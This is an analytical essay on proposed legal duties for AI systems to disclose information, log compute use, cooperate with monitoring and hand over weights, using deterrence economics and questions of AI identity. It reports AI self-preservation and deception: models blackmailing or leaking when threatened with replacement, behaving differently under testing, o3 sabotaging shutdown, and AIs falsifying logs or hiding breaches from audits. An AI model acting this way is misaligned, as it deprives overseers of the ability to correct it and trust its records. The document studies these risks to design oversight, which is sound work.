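# Enforcement-Facilitating Duties for AI Systems: Disclosure, Compute Logs, Cooperation with Monitoring and Copies of Weights

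## What enforcement-facilitating duties are and where the proposal comes from

An enforcement-facilitating duty is a legal duty meant to make breaches of another duty easier to detect, prove or punish. The duty to carry a number plate is a familiar example. Keeping to the speed limit is a primary duty because it governs the conduct lawmakers care about, which is how fast people drive. The number plate duty helps enforce that limit. When a camera catches a car speeding, officials can use the plate to trace someone to fine. A driver who covers the plate commits an offence even while keeping to the limit.

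Some scholars think that advanced AI systems should owe duties of both sorts in their own name, as a company does. The proposal comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) by Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. The primary duties they propose include a ban on an AI improving its own capabilities without human oversight. The enforcement-facilitating duties would require the AI to disclose information, log its use of computing power, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of its weights.

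An AI model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operating weights are the ones in use when a system acts, and they may differ from an earlier, tested version. One set of weights can run as many copies at once, and each running copy, with its own instructions and memory, is an instance. Compute is computing work, measured in chip-hours or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Monitoring is continuing observation, by people or other software, of a system's actions, reasoning or internal states.

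### Why the argument begins with rights

Most of the article is about rights, and it introduces the duties only late in the text. Salib and Goldstein discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans toward goals of their own. They expect such systems to be at least partly misaligned, meaning that the systems pursue goals humans do not want. An AI's "goals" and "expectations" here describe its behaviour, and the argument does not depend on the AI being conscious.

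Under present law an AI system is somebody's property, usually its developer's, and the developer has a commercial reason to get rid of a misaligned one. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A capable AI can therefore expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it. Either would defeat its goals, so it has reason to resist. Humans can foresee this resistance, which gives them reason to act against the AI first.

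Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it. Attacks by the AI include anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
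| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1,000 rather than nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if it does not. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary and only their order matters, but that order is an assumption, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the starting position as a different game.

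The obvious legal response, forbidding AIs to harm people and punishing those that do, fails in this setting because neither a fine nor deletion would leave an AI that already expects deletion worse off.

A legal promise not to delete AIs does little better. If the law penalises the worst treatment, an AI that submits to exploitation keeps something. The arrangement is stable only if the AI gets more than 1,000 by submitting (otherwise it would attack) and humans get more than 3,000 by exploiting it (otherwise they would do better to leave it alone). With 5,000 to divide, both conditions can be met, for instance if the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. But if one-sided attacks used up somewhat more value, leaving 3,999 to divide, no division would satisfy both conditions. Humans might also withdraw the promise once keeping it became burdensome.

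On this account, the game would change if AIs had three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to hold property and to sue in tort, that is, for wrongful harm. Contracts would work for small bargains. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for some compute, a court could enforce the deal, and the two sides could trade again the next day. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the claim. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earns, and tort rights would stop people from extorting it. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

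That count leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones. If each round counts for even 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total never reaches 5,000, however long the trading goes on. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too quick to say, in a footnote, that discounting would in general only mean more rounds of trade. The exact percentage doesn't matter, since the payoffs are schematic. But the same problem affects legal duties, because a law-breaking AI stands to lose largely its future trade. A system that gives little weight to the future, or that expects to be obsolete in a few months, has little to lose. Even a patient AI would attack if it expected humans to attack first. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium of the game after the grant of rights, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

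If the argument holds, it makes it possible to impose duties on AIs. An AI with money can pay damages, and a court can bar it from certain kinds of deal, much as a crooked lawyer loses his licence. The sanctions can be scaled to the breach. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview of June 2025, Filan asked whether such AIs would opt out of safety controls. Salib compared them to Jeff Bezos, who would presumably prefer not to comply with the laws of every place where Amazon does business, but complies because access to those markets is worth far more to him than whatever he could steal and take to Russia.

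A related proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would train AI agents to want to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein's duties rely instead on external penalties, so they do not depend on that training having succeeded.

### Low, moderate and high power

Rights also make their holders richer, which is why duties are needed. An AI with an income could buy data and compute to make itself more capable. It could also buy weapons or political influence, as rich humans sometimes do. To work out when this would be dangerous, Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels of power.

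- **Low-power** systems are those that humans can reliably control, however badly the interests of the two conflict. The article's example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly.
- **Moderate-power** systems have roughly human-level capabilities, with wide margins in both directions. They stand some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict could go badly for them.
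- **High-power** systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. They face no serious cost from a conflict and may need nothing that humans can offer.

Placing a system on the scale requires judging what it could become as well as testing what it can do now, which blurs the lower boundary. An AI that would become a serious threat if it had some money does not count as low-power, because it could already try to get money by persuading people to help it, or could copy itself across the internet. Salib and Goldstein accept that people will probably not know exactly when moderate-power systems are about to arrive.

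Granting rights to AI systems makes a difference only when the systems are moderately powerful. Low-power systems pose little danger to begin with, and with high-power ones, the article concludes, "We are dead either way." Granting rights to a moderate-power system averts a conflict that would otherwise be nearly certain, but the AI could still attack later. It could accept its rights, trade peacefully for some years, spend the proceeds on becoming more powerful, and attack once it reaches the high-power class. Humans would then have no chance of winning, though they would have had some chance at the start.

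The point at which an AI would stop gaining from trade with people depends on which resource it is short of, as well as on its intelligence. An AI that is short of chips does well to hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because maintenance would take chip time it could use for its goals. If it is short of energy, it does better not to hire people, because they need energy to stay alive and the AI would rather use that energy itself.

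The primary duties are there to block the path from moderate to high power, and an AI's continued enjoyment of its rights could depend on keeping them. Salib and Goldstein suggest these:

- An AI may not directly improve its own capabilities without human oversight.
- In a variation on that rule, an AI may not get better at particular tasks that AIs value and that humans still do more efficiently. This would preserve a reason to trade with people.
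- An AI may not build up its power indirectly, by investing in weapons or political influence.

These duties are examples, and the list has gaps. For instance, it contains no duty against self-copying, even though Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to reproduce earlier in the article, because copying is so cheap that AIs could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude. Withholding that right would not by itself forbid AIs from copying themselves.

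Breaches of such rules would also be hard to notice. An AI that spends a week of rented chip time making itself a better strategist has not yet hurt anyone, so there is no victim to call the police, as there is after a burglary. From outside the data centre, the work may look like any other computation. Salib and Goldstein expect that a breach will often do no immediate harm, which is why they would scale the penalty to the power gained, but no penalty can be applied until someone discovers the breach.

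### The text of the proposal

For that purpose they add what they call "ancillary enforcement-facilitating duties". The model is the public company, which gains access to public stock markets and in return must report regularly on its affairs. The duties themselves take up two sentences of a 92-page article. AIs could have to:

1. disclose various information to regulators;
2. log the tasks for which they used different amounts of compute;
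3. cooperate actively with monitoring;
4. share copies of their operating weights.

The second sentence ends with "and more". Salib and Goldstein do not specify which information an AI would disclose, how detailed the log would be, who would do the monitoring or who would hold the weights. They also do not explain how anyone would tell a true log from a false one. The duties fit the rest of the article, which opposes comprehensive privacy rights for AIs.

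The 2025 draft of Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* has a comma between the second and third items, which makes keeping compute logs and cooperating with monitoring separate duties. The journal version lacks the comma, so read literally, it requires AIs to keep compute logs in order to cooperate with monitoring, which leaves three duties instead of four. The comma was most likely lost in editing, and the draft makes better sense. An AI keeps logs about itself, but others do the monitoring, so it could keep accurate logs while obstructing monitoring, or cooperate with monitoring while keeping poor logs.

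The interview supports the draft's reading. Salib told Filan that this part of the paper was "not fully worked out", but he separated "object-level duties", such as not stealing from people's bank accounts, from "second-order information duties". He compared the second kind to corporate reporting requirements, which make a company reveal what it is doing without making it change its business. He discussed monitoring separately, and thought that some techniques from AI control could serve as a kind of law enforcement for AIs. Researchers in that field develop ways to keep an untrusted system from doing damage, such as having a second AI check any code it proposes to run.

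Salib also put a limit on these duties. If the owner uses monitoring to make the AI do always and only what the owner wants, that amounts to the "attack" move from the original game, and the AI again has a reason to resist. The duties have to reveal enough to give people confidence, but burden the AI less than it gains by taking part in the market. He did not say where that balance lies, and it may differ from one system to another. He illustrated the duties with an AI that tests suggest is a little like a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a machine that would turn everything within reach into paperclips. Such an AI might have contract and property rights and still have to report how it uses all of its raw metal.

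### The law as it stands

No AI system now owes any of these duties in its own name, because current law gives AIs neither rights nor duties, whatever their capabilities. Several American states have moved to keep it that way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws denying AI legal personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, lists it as passed. The Idaho and Utah measures bar government entities from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*. Those states would apparently have to amend their laws before an AI could hold property there or answer for a breach, unless the duties fell on a legal entity that AIs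 run, such as the "A-corp" that Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have proposed.

Developers already owe some similar duties. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. In the United States, a state law that takes effect in January 2027 will require model makers with revenue above $500 million to maintain safeguards against users creating bioweapons or autonomous hacking tools. They will also have to audit those safeguards every year and report incidents promptly, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. Under both laws, the company owes these duties and the model owes none, so the company is responsible if a report is false or never arrives.

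## Why a duty to produce evidence can deter violations

The usual economic model of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect it to bring more benefit than other uses of their time and resources. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits. The model is easy to apply to an AI because it doesn't rely on a theory of conscience or character.

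Let g be what the offender gains from a violation, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. If the offender cares only about average results, the penalty deters the violation when g is no more than p × F.

Suppose an AI agent has assets of 100 and would gain 40 by breaking a ban on unsupervised self-improvement. The penalty is 100, and officials detect one such violation in five. The expected penalty is then 20, so the agent can expect a net gain of 20 from the violation.

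Lawmakers could raise the expected penalty by increasing either the fine or the chance of detection. A fine of 200 would bring the expected penalty to 40, just enough to deter, and raising fines costs the state much less than improving detection. But an AI that owns 100 can't pay 200. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has argued that judgment-proof parties take too little care because they can lose no more than they own. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the same point as a main reason why the law holds companies liable for what their employees do. Employees often cannot pay for the harm they cause, so rare but enormous fines do not work on them.

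When a fine is too small to deter a human offender, prison can make up some of the shortfall. There is no obvious equivalent for an AI, so the maximum penalty F, here 100, has to cover everything the law can take from it, including its right to keep trading. If F cannot be raised, deterrence requires a higher probability of detection, p. Suppose that truthful logs of what the AI used its compute for would let officials detect half of all violations. The expected penalty would then be 50, which exceeds the AI's gain of 40, so it would no longer benefit from the violation.

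Becker mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. AI agents may not respond this way, but the argument for logs doesn't depend on it, because the limit on what an AI can pay is enough reason to require them.

### Missing logs and false logs

An AI that has broken the ban has a reason to withhold the proof. If it keeps no log, the chance of detection falls back to 0.2. The law therefore needs a separate penalty, L, for a missing log. Regulators can impose L without proving any other violation, just as police can fine a driver for a missing number plate.

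An AI that violates the ban and withholds the log gains 40, expects to lose 20 for the violation and is certain to lose L for withholding, so L must be at least 20 to deter the violation. L must be higher to get truthful logs from AIs that will violate the ban anyway, such as one that would gain 60 from doing so. Such an AI expects to lose 50 if it logs truthfully and 20 + L if it withholds the log, so it does better to log truthfully only if L is at least 30.

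Some existing laws penalize failure to report an incident separately from the incident itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, cite the American statute on hazardous waste, under which failing to report a release of dangerous substances can bring a fine or prison. Hit-and-run laws treat drivers similarly.

The figures of 20 and 30 assume that the AI can pay L on top of F. If it owns only 100, L adds nothing when officials also catch the violation, because the AI has already lost everything. L then matters only in the other 80 percent of cases, so the two thresholds rise to 25 and 37.5. The original figures also assume that regulators always notice a missing log, but they will not notice one if they don't know that the AI rented the chips and ran the computation.

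Instead of withholding the log, the AI could falsify it. Let a be the chance that an independent audit exposes a false log. The AI escapes only if officials miss the violation (probability 0.8) and the audit misses the false log (probability 1 − a), so its chance of losing everything is 1 − 0.8(1 − a). To deter a violation worth 40, that chance must be at least 0.4, so audits must catch at least 25 percent of false logs.

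| What the violator does | To deter the violation | To make truthful logging the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the log and can pay L on top of 100 | L of at least 20 | L of at least 30 |
| Withholds the log and owns only 100 | L of at least 25 | L of at least 37.5 |
| Falsifies the log and owns only 100 | Audits catch at least 25% | Audits catch at least 37.5% |

If an AI were richer, lawmakers could make up for weak audits by raising the fine for lying. If it could pay a separate fine of 400 for a false log, catching 5 percent of false logs would be enough. For an AI that owns only 100, no fine can make up for an audit rate below 25 percent.

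Another drawback of larger fines is that they encourage concealment. Sanchirico (2006) argued in *Detection Avoidance* that a penalty discourages violations but also gives those who still commit them a reason to spend more on hiding them. In the example, cutting the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers a violator's expected fine by 30. If the AI were richer and the fine were 300, it could profitably spend up to 90 on the same cut. Punishing concealment doesn't end the problem, because the violator then has a reason to hide the concealment too.

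Chris Sanchirico, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that penalties were a relatively weak remedy for cover-ups. He was writing after the collapse of Enron, the American energy company whose auditor destroyed documents just before an investigation. In response, Congress had widened the crime of obstruction of justice, and the federal sentencing commission had in effect doubled the sentence for substantial obstruction. Sanchirico preferred to design investigations so that cover-ups are hard to sustain, by exploiting the limits of human thinking and the fragility of conspiracies. Questioning two suspects separately, for example, exploits both.

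This advice may not carry over to AIs. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) says that AI agents might soon have memories that do not decay and near-perfect reasoning about what their own copies are thinking. Such an agent could keep a false log consistent for years, and its copies could tell the same story without conferring. Auditors could not count on it to slip up, so they would need evidence that the AI does not control.

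The audit rate may also fall over time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies Becker's model to the training of AI systems and finds that stronger penalties can weaken the incentive to audit. Once the penalties work, auditors mostly examine systems that have done nothing wrong, which costs money and produces false alarms. The paper is about audits during training, but a regulator whose inspectors have found nothing for three years would be similarly tempted to cut back. If audits in the example then caught only 10 percent of false logs, the violation would be profitable again. A minimum audit rate fixed by law would guard against such cuts.

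### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

A log that records a violation amounts to a confession, which the law could reward with a lower penalty. Kaplow and Shavell found that, in a model where officials examine people at random, the best reduced penalty equals the expected penalty for staying silent. If the probability of examination (p) is 0.5 and the full penalty (F) is 100, the reduced penalty is 50.

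An offender then loses nothing by confessing. The offence is also no more attractive than before, because the expected penalty is still 50. But officials have less work to do. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AIs break a rule. If none confess, officials must examine 500 AIs to check half of them. If the 300 confess, officials need to check only half of the other 700, which is 350.

However, leniency cannot replace a duty to keep logs, because it lowers the cost of achieving a given level of deterrence but does not raise that level, as logs do. At the original detection rate of 0.2, the reduced penalty would be 20. An AI that gains 40 from self-improvement would therefore break the ban, confess and pay 20, for a net gain of 20.

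Kaplow and Shavell also liken the reduced penalty to a tax, which people pay if an act is worth more to them than the tax. That may suit a factory's emissions, but it suits a ban on self-improvement less well, because the ban is meant to stop any AI from becoming too powerful to govern, however much it would be willing to pay. They also mention in passing that early reports can limit the damage, as when prompt news of a toxic spill allows someone to contain it. This is a better reason for leniency here, because people who learn of an unauthorised upgrade on the first day may still be able to undo it.

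Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why offenders might not confess even when confessing reduces the penalty. Some do not realise that they have broken a rule. Others know that their own risk of detection is unusually low. An AI that faces a penalty of 100 and puts its risk at 5 percent will confess only if the reduced penalty is 5 or less. Leniency also saves little enforcement effort where officials watch everyone continuously. For example, the police need about as many officers at the roadside whether or not some drivers announce that they intend to speed.

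### When record-keeping raises the record-keeper's own fines

In the example so far, the AI that keeps the log also commits the violation. A company that runs many AI agents is more like an employer. Law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman asked how the law should treat an employer whose staff break it. The traditional rule, strict vicarious liability, makes the employer pay for every offence that comes to light, however hard the employer tried to prevent it.

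Arlen and Kraakman found that this rule can discourage a company from monitoring its own staff. Monitoring deters some violations, but it also exposes a larger share of the rest, and the company pays for each violation exposed. Suppose that a company's agents commit ten violations a year, a fifth of them come to light, and the company pays 100 for each of those, or 200 in total. If it starts keeping good logs, violations fall to six, but half of them now come to light, and it pays 300. Society is better off because there are fewer violations, but the company pays 100 more, even if keeping the logs costs nothing.

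Arlen and Kraakman prefer to make monitoring and reporting duties in their own right. A company that neglects these duties faces a high penalty, while one that fulfils them pays a lower fine for each detected violation, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each violation does harm of 20 and half are detected, the fine is 40. Six violations cost the company 120 on average, instead of the 200 it paid before it kept logs. Arlen and Kraakman thought that the American sentencing guidelines, which already reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes, did not give adequate incentives to monitor and report.

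Such duties can also make a company's warnings to its own agents more believable. Punishing or reporting an agent after an offence costs the company money, so the agent may doubt that the company will carry out its warnings. A legal duty to report gives the company a reason to follow through.

How much leniency is safe depends on which entity owes the duties. A discount of this size would be a mistake where the AI itself decides whether to break the rule. At a fine of 40 and a detection rate of 0.5, the expected penalty is 20, so a violation worth 40 becomes profitable again. In the example, the fine for an AI that keeps truthful logs can fall from 100 to 80 but no lower. Even that small reduction helps, because a violator would then do at least as well by logging truthfully as by lying once audits caught 25 percent of false logs, instead of 37.5 percent.

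### How large the penalty should be

A breach of the primary duties may harm nobody at first, so Salib and Goldstein would base damages on how far the breach moves the AI toward having more power than humans can govern. They expect the resulting penalties to look severe by human standards.

In Becker's terms, the penalty has to reach g divided by p, which is 80 when the AI keeps truthful logs and 200 when it keeps none. Deterrence depends on the AI's gain, and Salib and Goldstein's measure is a reasonable stand-in for it, since more power helps with almost any goal. A court would still have to estimate how much more capable the breach made the AI and how much closer that brought it to escaping control. Testing the AI as it was before and after the breach could help with the first estimate, if someone has kept a copy of the earlier version. For the second, the court would need to know where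 the danger threshold lies, which nobody does, and the same improvement could be trivial for one system but enough to let another escape control.

Misjudging the gain in either direction matters. If the court puts the gain at 20 instead of 40, it sets the fine at 40, and the violation is still profitable. If it puts the gain at 80, the fine is 160, which is more than the AI owns. Lawmakers could instead base penalties on something measurable, such as the amount of compute used for the forbidden training. That would be easier to apply but crude, because a clever change of method may add more capability than a training run that uses a lot of compute.

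Taking everything an AI has for every breach would also weaken deterrence, because an AI that would lose everything for a small violation risks nothing more by committing a large one. Economists call this the problem of marginal deterrence. It limits how severely the law can punish minor breaches, including honest failures to keep a log.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that excessive penalties could make it impossible for AIs to take part in ordinary trade. This danger comes mostly from error. Kaplow and Shavell's model allows for examiners who clear some of the guilty and convict some of the innocent. Suppose that officials examine half of all AIs, wrongly clearing one in ten of the violators they examine and wrongly convicting one in ten of the honest AIs. A violator then loses 45 on average, and an honest AI loses 5. The difference of 40 is only just enough to deter the violation. An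 honest AI that earns less than 5 from lawful trade in the same period is better off leaving the market. Tripling the fine, for AIs rich enough to pay it, would raise an honest AI's average loss to 15.

Salib and Goldstein reply that harsh penalties are less of a burden on unusually competent actors, who find it easier to comply. This addresses the worry about accidental breaches, but it doesn't help an AI that complied and is penalized because of an examiner's mistake. Good logs might help such an AI prove its innocence, which gives honest AIs their own reason to keep them.

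Humans must also be willing to impose the penalty. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a paperclip maximizer that gives no weight to human welfare and can either buy zinc from people or steal it. The AI trades if it expects people to punish theft, but people punish theft only if it harms them more than punishing it would, so they may tolerate small thefts. Breaking one of the primary duties often does no immediate harm, while cutting off a productive AI immediately costs its customers money, so a regulator would be under pressure to leave the breach unpunished. One sanction the paper considers is the loss of a bond that the AI has posted in advance. Keeping the bond costs the regulator little, which makes the threat more credible, and the bond guarantees that there is something to take.

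It is uncertain how far this applies to AI systems in practice. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation of pricing programs that learn by trial and error and can come to keep prices high together. When the researchers added a penalty for prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose and almost vanished when the penalty was large. But this penalty was built directly into the rule by which the programs learned and applied every time, whereas an AI would have to foresee a fine and might escape it.

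*Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares incidents involving AI systems, found no match in those incidents for classical deterrence, in which an offender anticipates a sanction and holds back. In other research, it found parallels to what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders change how they offend instead of stopping. None of these systems had property or a legal right to trade, so the findings don't show how an AI that could lose such things would behave. They do suggest that evasion is at least as likely a response to penalties as obedience.

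### Training AIs to obey instead

If penalties are this hard to get right, designing AIs to obey the law may look like a better option. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require this, especially in government and other high-stakes settings, where agents would have to refuse illegal orders. It calls an agent that serves its user regardless of the law an "AI henchman". Government is its main example because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of liability does little to deter them.

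The proposal still imposes legal duties on AIs, but for a different purpose. Salib and Goldstein argue that a duty without rights is pointless because an AI with no rights has nothing to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues instead use duties to define what the AI must be built to do, which can work even if the AI owns nothing.

In his separate essay, O'Keefe considers the simpler alternative of calling an AI's act illegal whenever the same act by a human would be. He points out that this cannot work for laws written specifically for AIs, because no human could break them. An AI's duties to log its own compute and hand over its own weights are laws of that kind, so anyone who wants to train AIs to follow them must still impose them on AIs as real duties.

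Training an AI to follow the law reliably would solve several problems in the worked example, because the AI would keep truthful logs even when p is low, its assets are small and nobody audits it. But it is hard to know whether the training has worked. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the law could impose duties on AIs without making them legal persons, but doubts that developers can make obedience last. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a system obeys while it is observed and stops when oversight weakens.

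It cites experiments that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran on 16 leading models in 2025. The researchers gave each model a harmless goal in a simulated company, then either threatened to replace it or set its goal against the company's. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not end it. In another study the paper cites, 5 of 25 models behaved measurably differently depending on whether the situation looked like a test or like real use.

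Hernandez Delgado also reports some contrary evidence. In one test, eight models received 322 requests for help in violating the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90 percent of them. But these requests were blatant, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that subtle violations are much harder to test for. It adds that developers who train models to score well on tests of legal compliance may inadvertently steer them toward violations that are hard to detect.

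*Deviant Machines* raises a related worry that punishing a model through training may teach it to evade detection unless developers keep the behaviour they penalise separate from the signals they monitor. Likewise, if a developer retrained a model every time its log revealed a breach, the model might learn to keep breaches out of its logs while still committing them, and the logs would lose their value as evidence.

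Hernandez Delgado concludes that law for AIs should work as it does for people. Most people are brought up to obey the law, but the legal system is still designed to detect, deter and punish breaches. On this view, training AIs to obey the law reduces the number of violations that penalties must deter, and records show whether that training works outside the laboratory.

In some runs of the Anthropic experiments, the prospect of replacement was enough to set off the harmful behaviour, so the models responded to an expected loss by resisting it. This fits Salib and Goldstein's claim that threatening an AI with deletion makes conflict more likely, and it suggests that milder penalties, which leave the AI with something worth keeping, would be safer.

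Such penalties might not require giving AIs full legal rights. Hernandez Delgado suggests setting aside a pool of money or compute in an AI's name, from which courts could take fines. The paper also describes a draft scheme by the law professor Gabriel Weil, in which trusted people make contracts for an AI's benefit and informally promise the AI that they will pass on what they receive. The AI would then have something to lose, but it might reasonably give the promise little weight because no court would enforce it.

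### AIs too powerful to punish

All of this assumes that humans can collect the fine. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might make no sense against a powerful AI outside human control. Once such a system can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own compute or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. In the model, p and F then both fall toward zero. A duty to keep logs can't make up for that, because the AI would have no reason to comply.

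Salib and Goldstein concede the point for high-power systems. They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to count as one, because wars destroy much of what the winner hoped to gain. In their example, a war between humans and AIs destroys 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent on average, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more.

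The same figures imply a ceiling on penalties, which falls quickly as the AI's chance of winning a fight rises. Suppose the AI holds half of all resources. With a 50 percent chance of winning, it would accept a fine of up to 10 percent of the total rather than fight. At 60 percent, fighting is worth 48 percent of the total to it, so the largest fine it would accept is 2 percent. At 62.5 percent, it would not accept any fine. Peace would still be possible even if the AI were certain to win, because it would lose a fifth of the total by fighting, but a settlement would have to leave it with at least four-fifths.

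The law may therefore lose its power to punish an AI well before the reasons for peace disappear. Each undetected act of self-improvement brings that point closer, because it raises the AI's chance of winning a conflict and so lowers the largest penalty humans can impose. A log that exposes the first such act within a week is therefore far more useful than one that exposes it a year later.

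## Who would owe the duties: the model, the instance, the AI-run company or the developer

A log can expose a breach within a week only if someone is required to file it, and a law requiring "the AI" to file a report leaves unclear who that is. One set of weights can run as thousands of instances at once. Instances start other instances, pass work to other companies' models and stop running when the task ends.

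*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a network-analysis service that runs on an OpenAI model, while small open-source Qwen models probe the router and look for nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them all. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using the neighbours' connections, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen instances had consulted an outside mapping service and passed data back to the larger models, which worked out new settings together. Something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one proposed route. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen instances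 shut down long ago.

If a statute required "the AI" to log its actions, officials could not tell which of these systems had broken it, or even how many there were. The duty could fall on the model, the instance, the AI-run company or the developer.

| | Who can file | Who holds the records | What it can lose | After copying or retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The weights** | Nobody, until someone runs them | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded the weights | Nothing | All copies are identical, so no copy is the obvious filer |
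| **An instance** | The instance, while it runs | Whoever runs it | Nothing, under present law | The duty ends with the instance |
| **An A-corp** | Any AI with the right key | The A-corp, for acts it has signed | Its own property | The A-corp continues until someone dissolves it |
| **The developer or user** | Its staff, or the user in person | The developer has weights and server logs; the user has instructions and results | Its own assets | The duty continues while the person or company exists |

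### Weights and instances

A duty on the weights would treat all instances of a model as a single party, even though the instances of a popular model work for different customers on different tasks. If the fine for one instance's missing log came out of a fund they all shared, that instance might lose almost nothing.

Arbel and colleagues use identical twins to illustrate the difficulty of deciding what counts as one agent. Betty misbehaves, and the authorities always punish Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, the punishment will not deter her. If each twin is happy so long as either of them prospers, Anna will give Betty all her own money and then confess to whatever Betty does. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, because penalties work only if the law groups things by shared goals.

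The article uses "thick identity" to mean sorting AI entities into lasting agents with coherent goals. Thin identity only ties each AI act to a responsible human, much as banks must identify their customers so that officials can trace laundered money. In the story, thin identity would let the FBI find the person behind the mysterious Claude, but penalising the AI itself would require thick identity.

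Nobody knows whether the instances of one model share goals in the relevant sense. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that the machine held the model's only copy, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. This evidence is weak because the added sentence also makes the situation sound more serious. A legislature could not safely assume either that all instances of a model make up one agent or that each is a separate agent.

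Placing the duty on each instance would produce a vast number of filers. Most would have nothing to report, and none would have anything to lose by not complying. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a context window (the text a model is working from) together with the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. Under this definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance.

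The instance is more useful as a unit of record-keeping. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an ID, with a unique identifier and attributes such as test results, past incidents and links to the instances it created or that created it. An investigator could then trace a short-lived sub-agent to its source. The ID could stay accessible after the instance stops, just as banks keep records for set periods. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) goes further by cryptographically binding an agent's identity to that of a human owner.

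An ID helps only if it belongs to the instance that presents it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Digital signatures and secure connections guard against much of this, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that attackers could also steal IDs. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments. In their example, a financial service might limit how often an instance without an ID could use it, but would not block it.

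### How an A-corp would work

The law already treats a company as the same company after all its staff and shareholders have changed. The A-corp would extend this idea to shifting groups of AIs. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans would own it and would be legally required to disclose their ownership, which many American states do not require for ordinary limited liability companies.

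AIs would run the A-corp with a cryptographic key, a secret number that produces signatures anyone can check. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. In the story, Claude might hold the key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". It could let one instance inspect the network settings without changing them, and let another spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the signature and the token's limits, but would not need to know whether it was dealing with the same instance as yesterday.

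Any act that carries a valid signature counts as the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would recognise no smaller AI party inside it. A signed report therefore counts as filed by the A-corp, and if a log due on Friday does not arrive, the A-corp is in breach even if the instance that should have written it no longer exists. Each signature also leads back through the tokens to the key and then to the human owner, which supplies thin identity.

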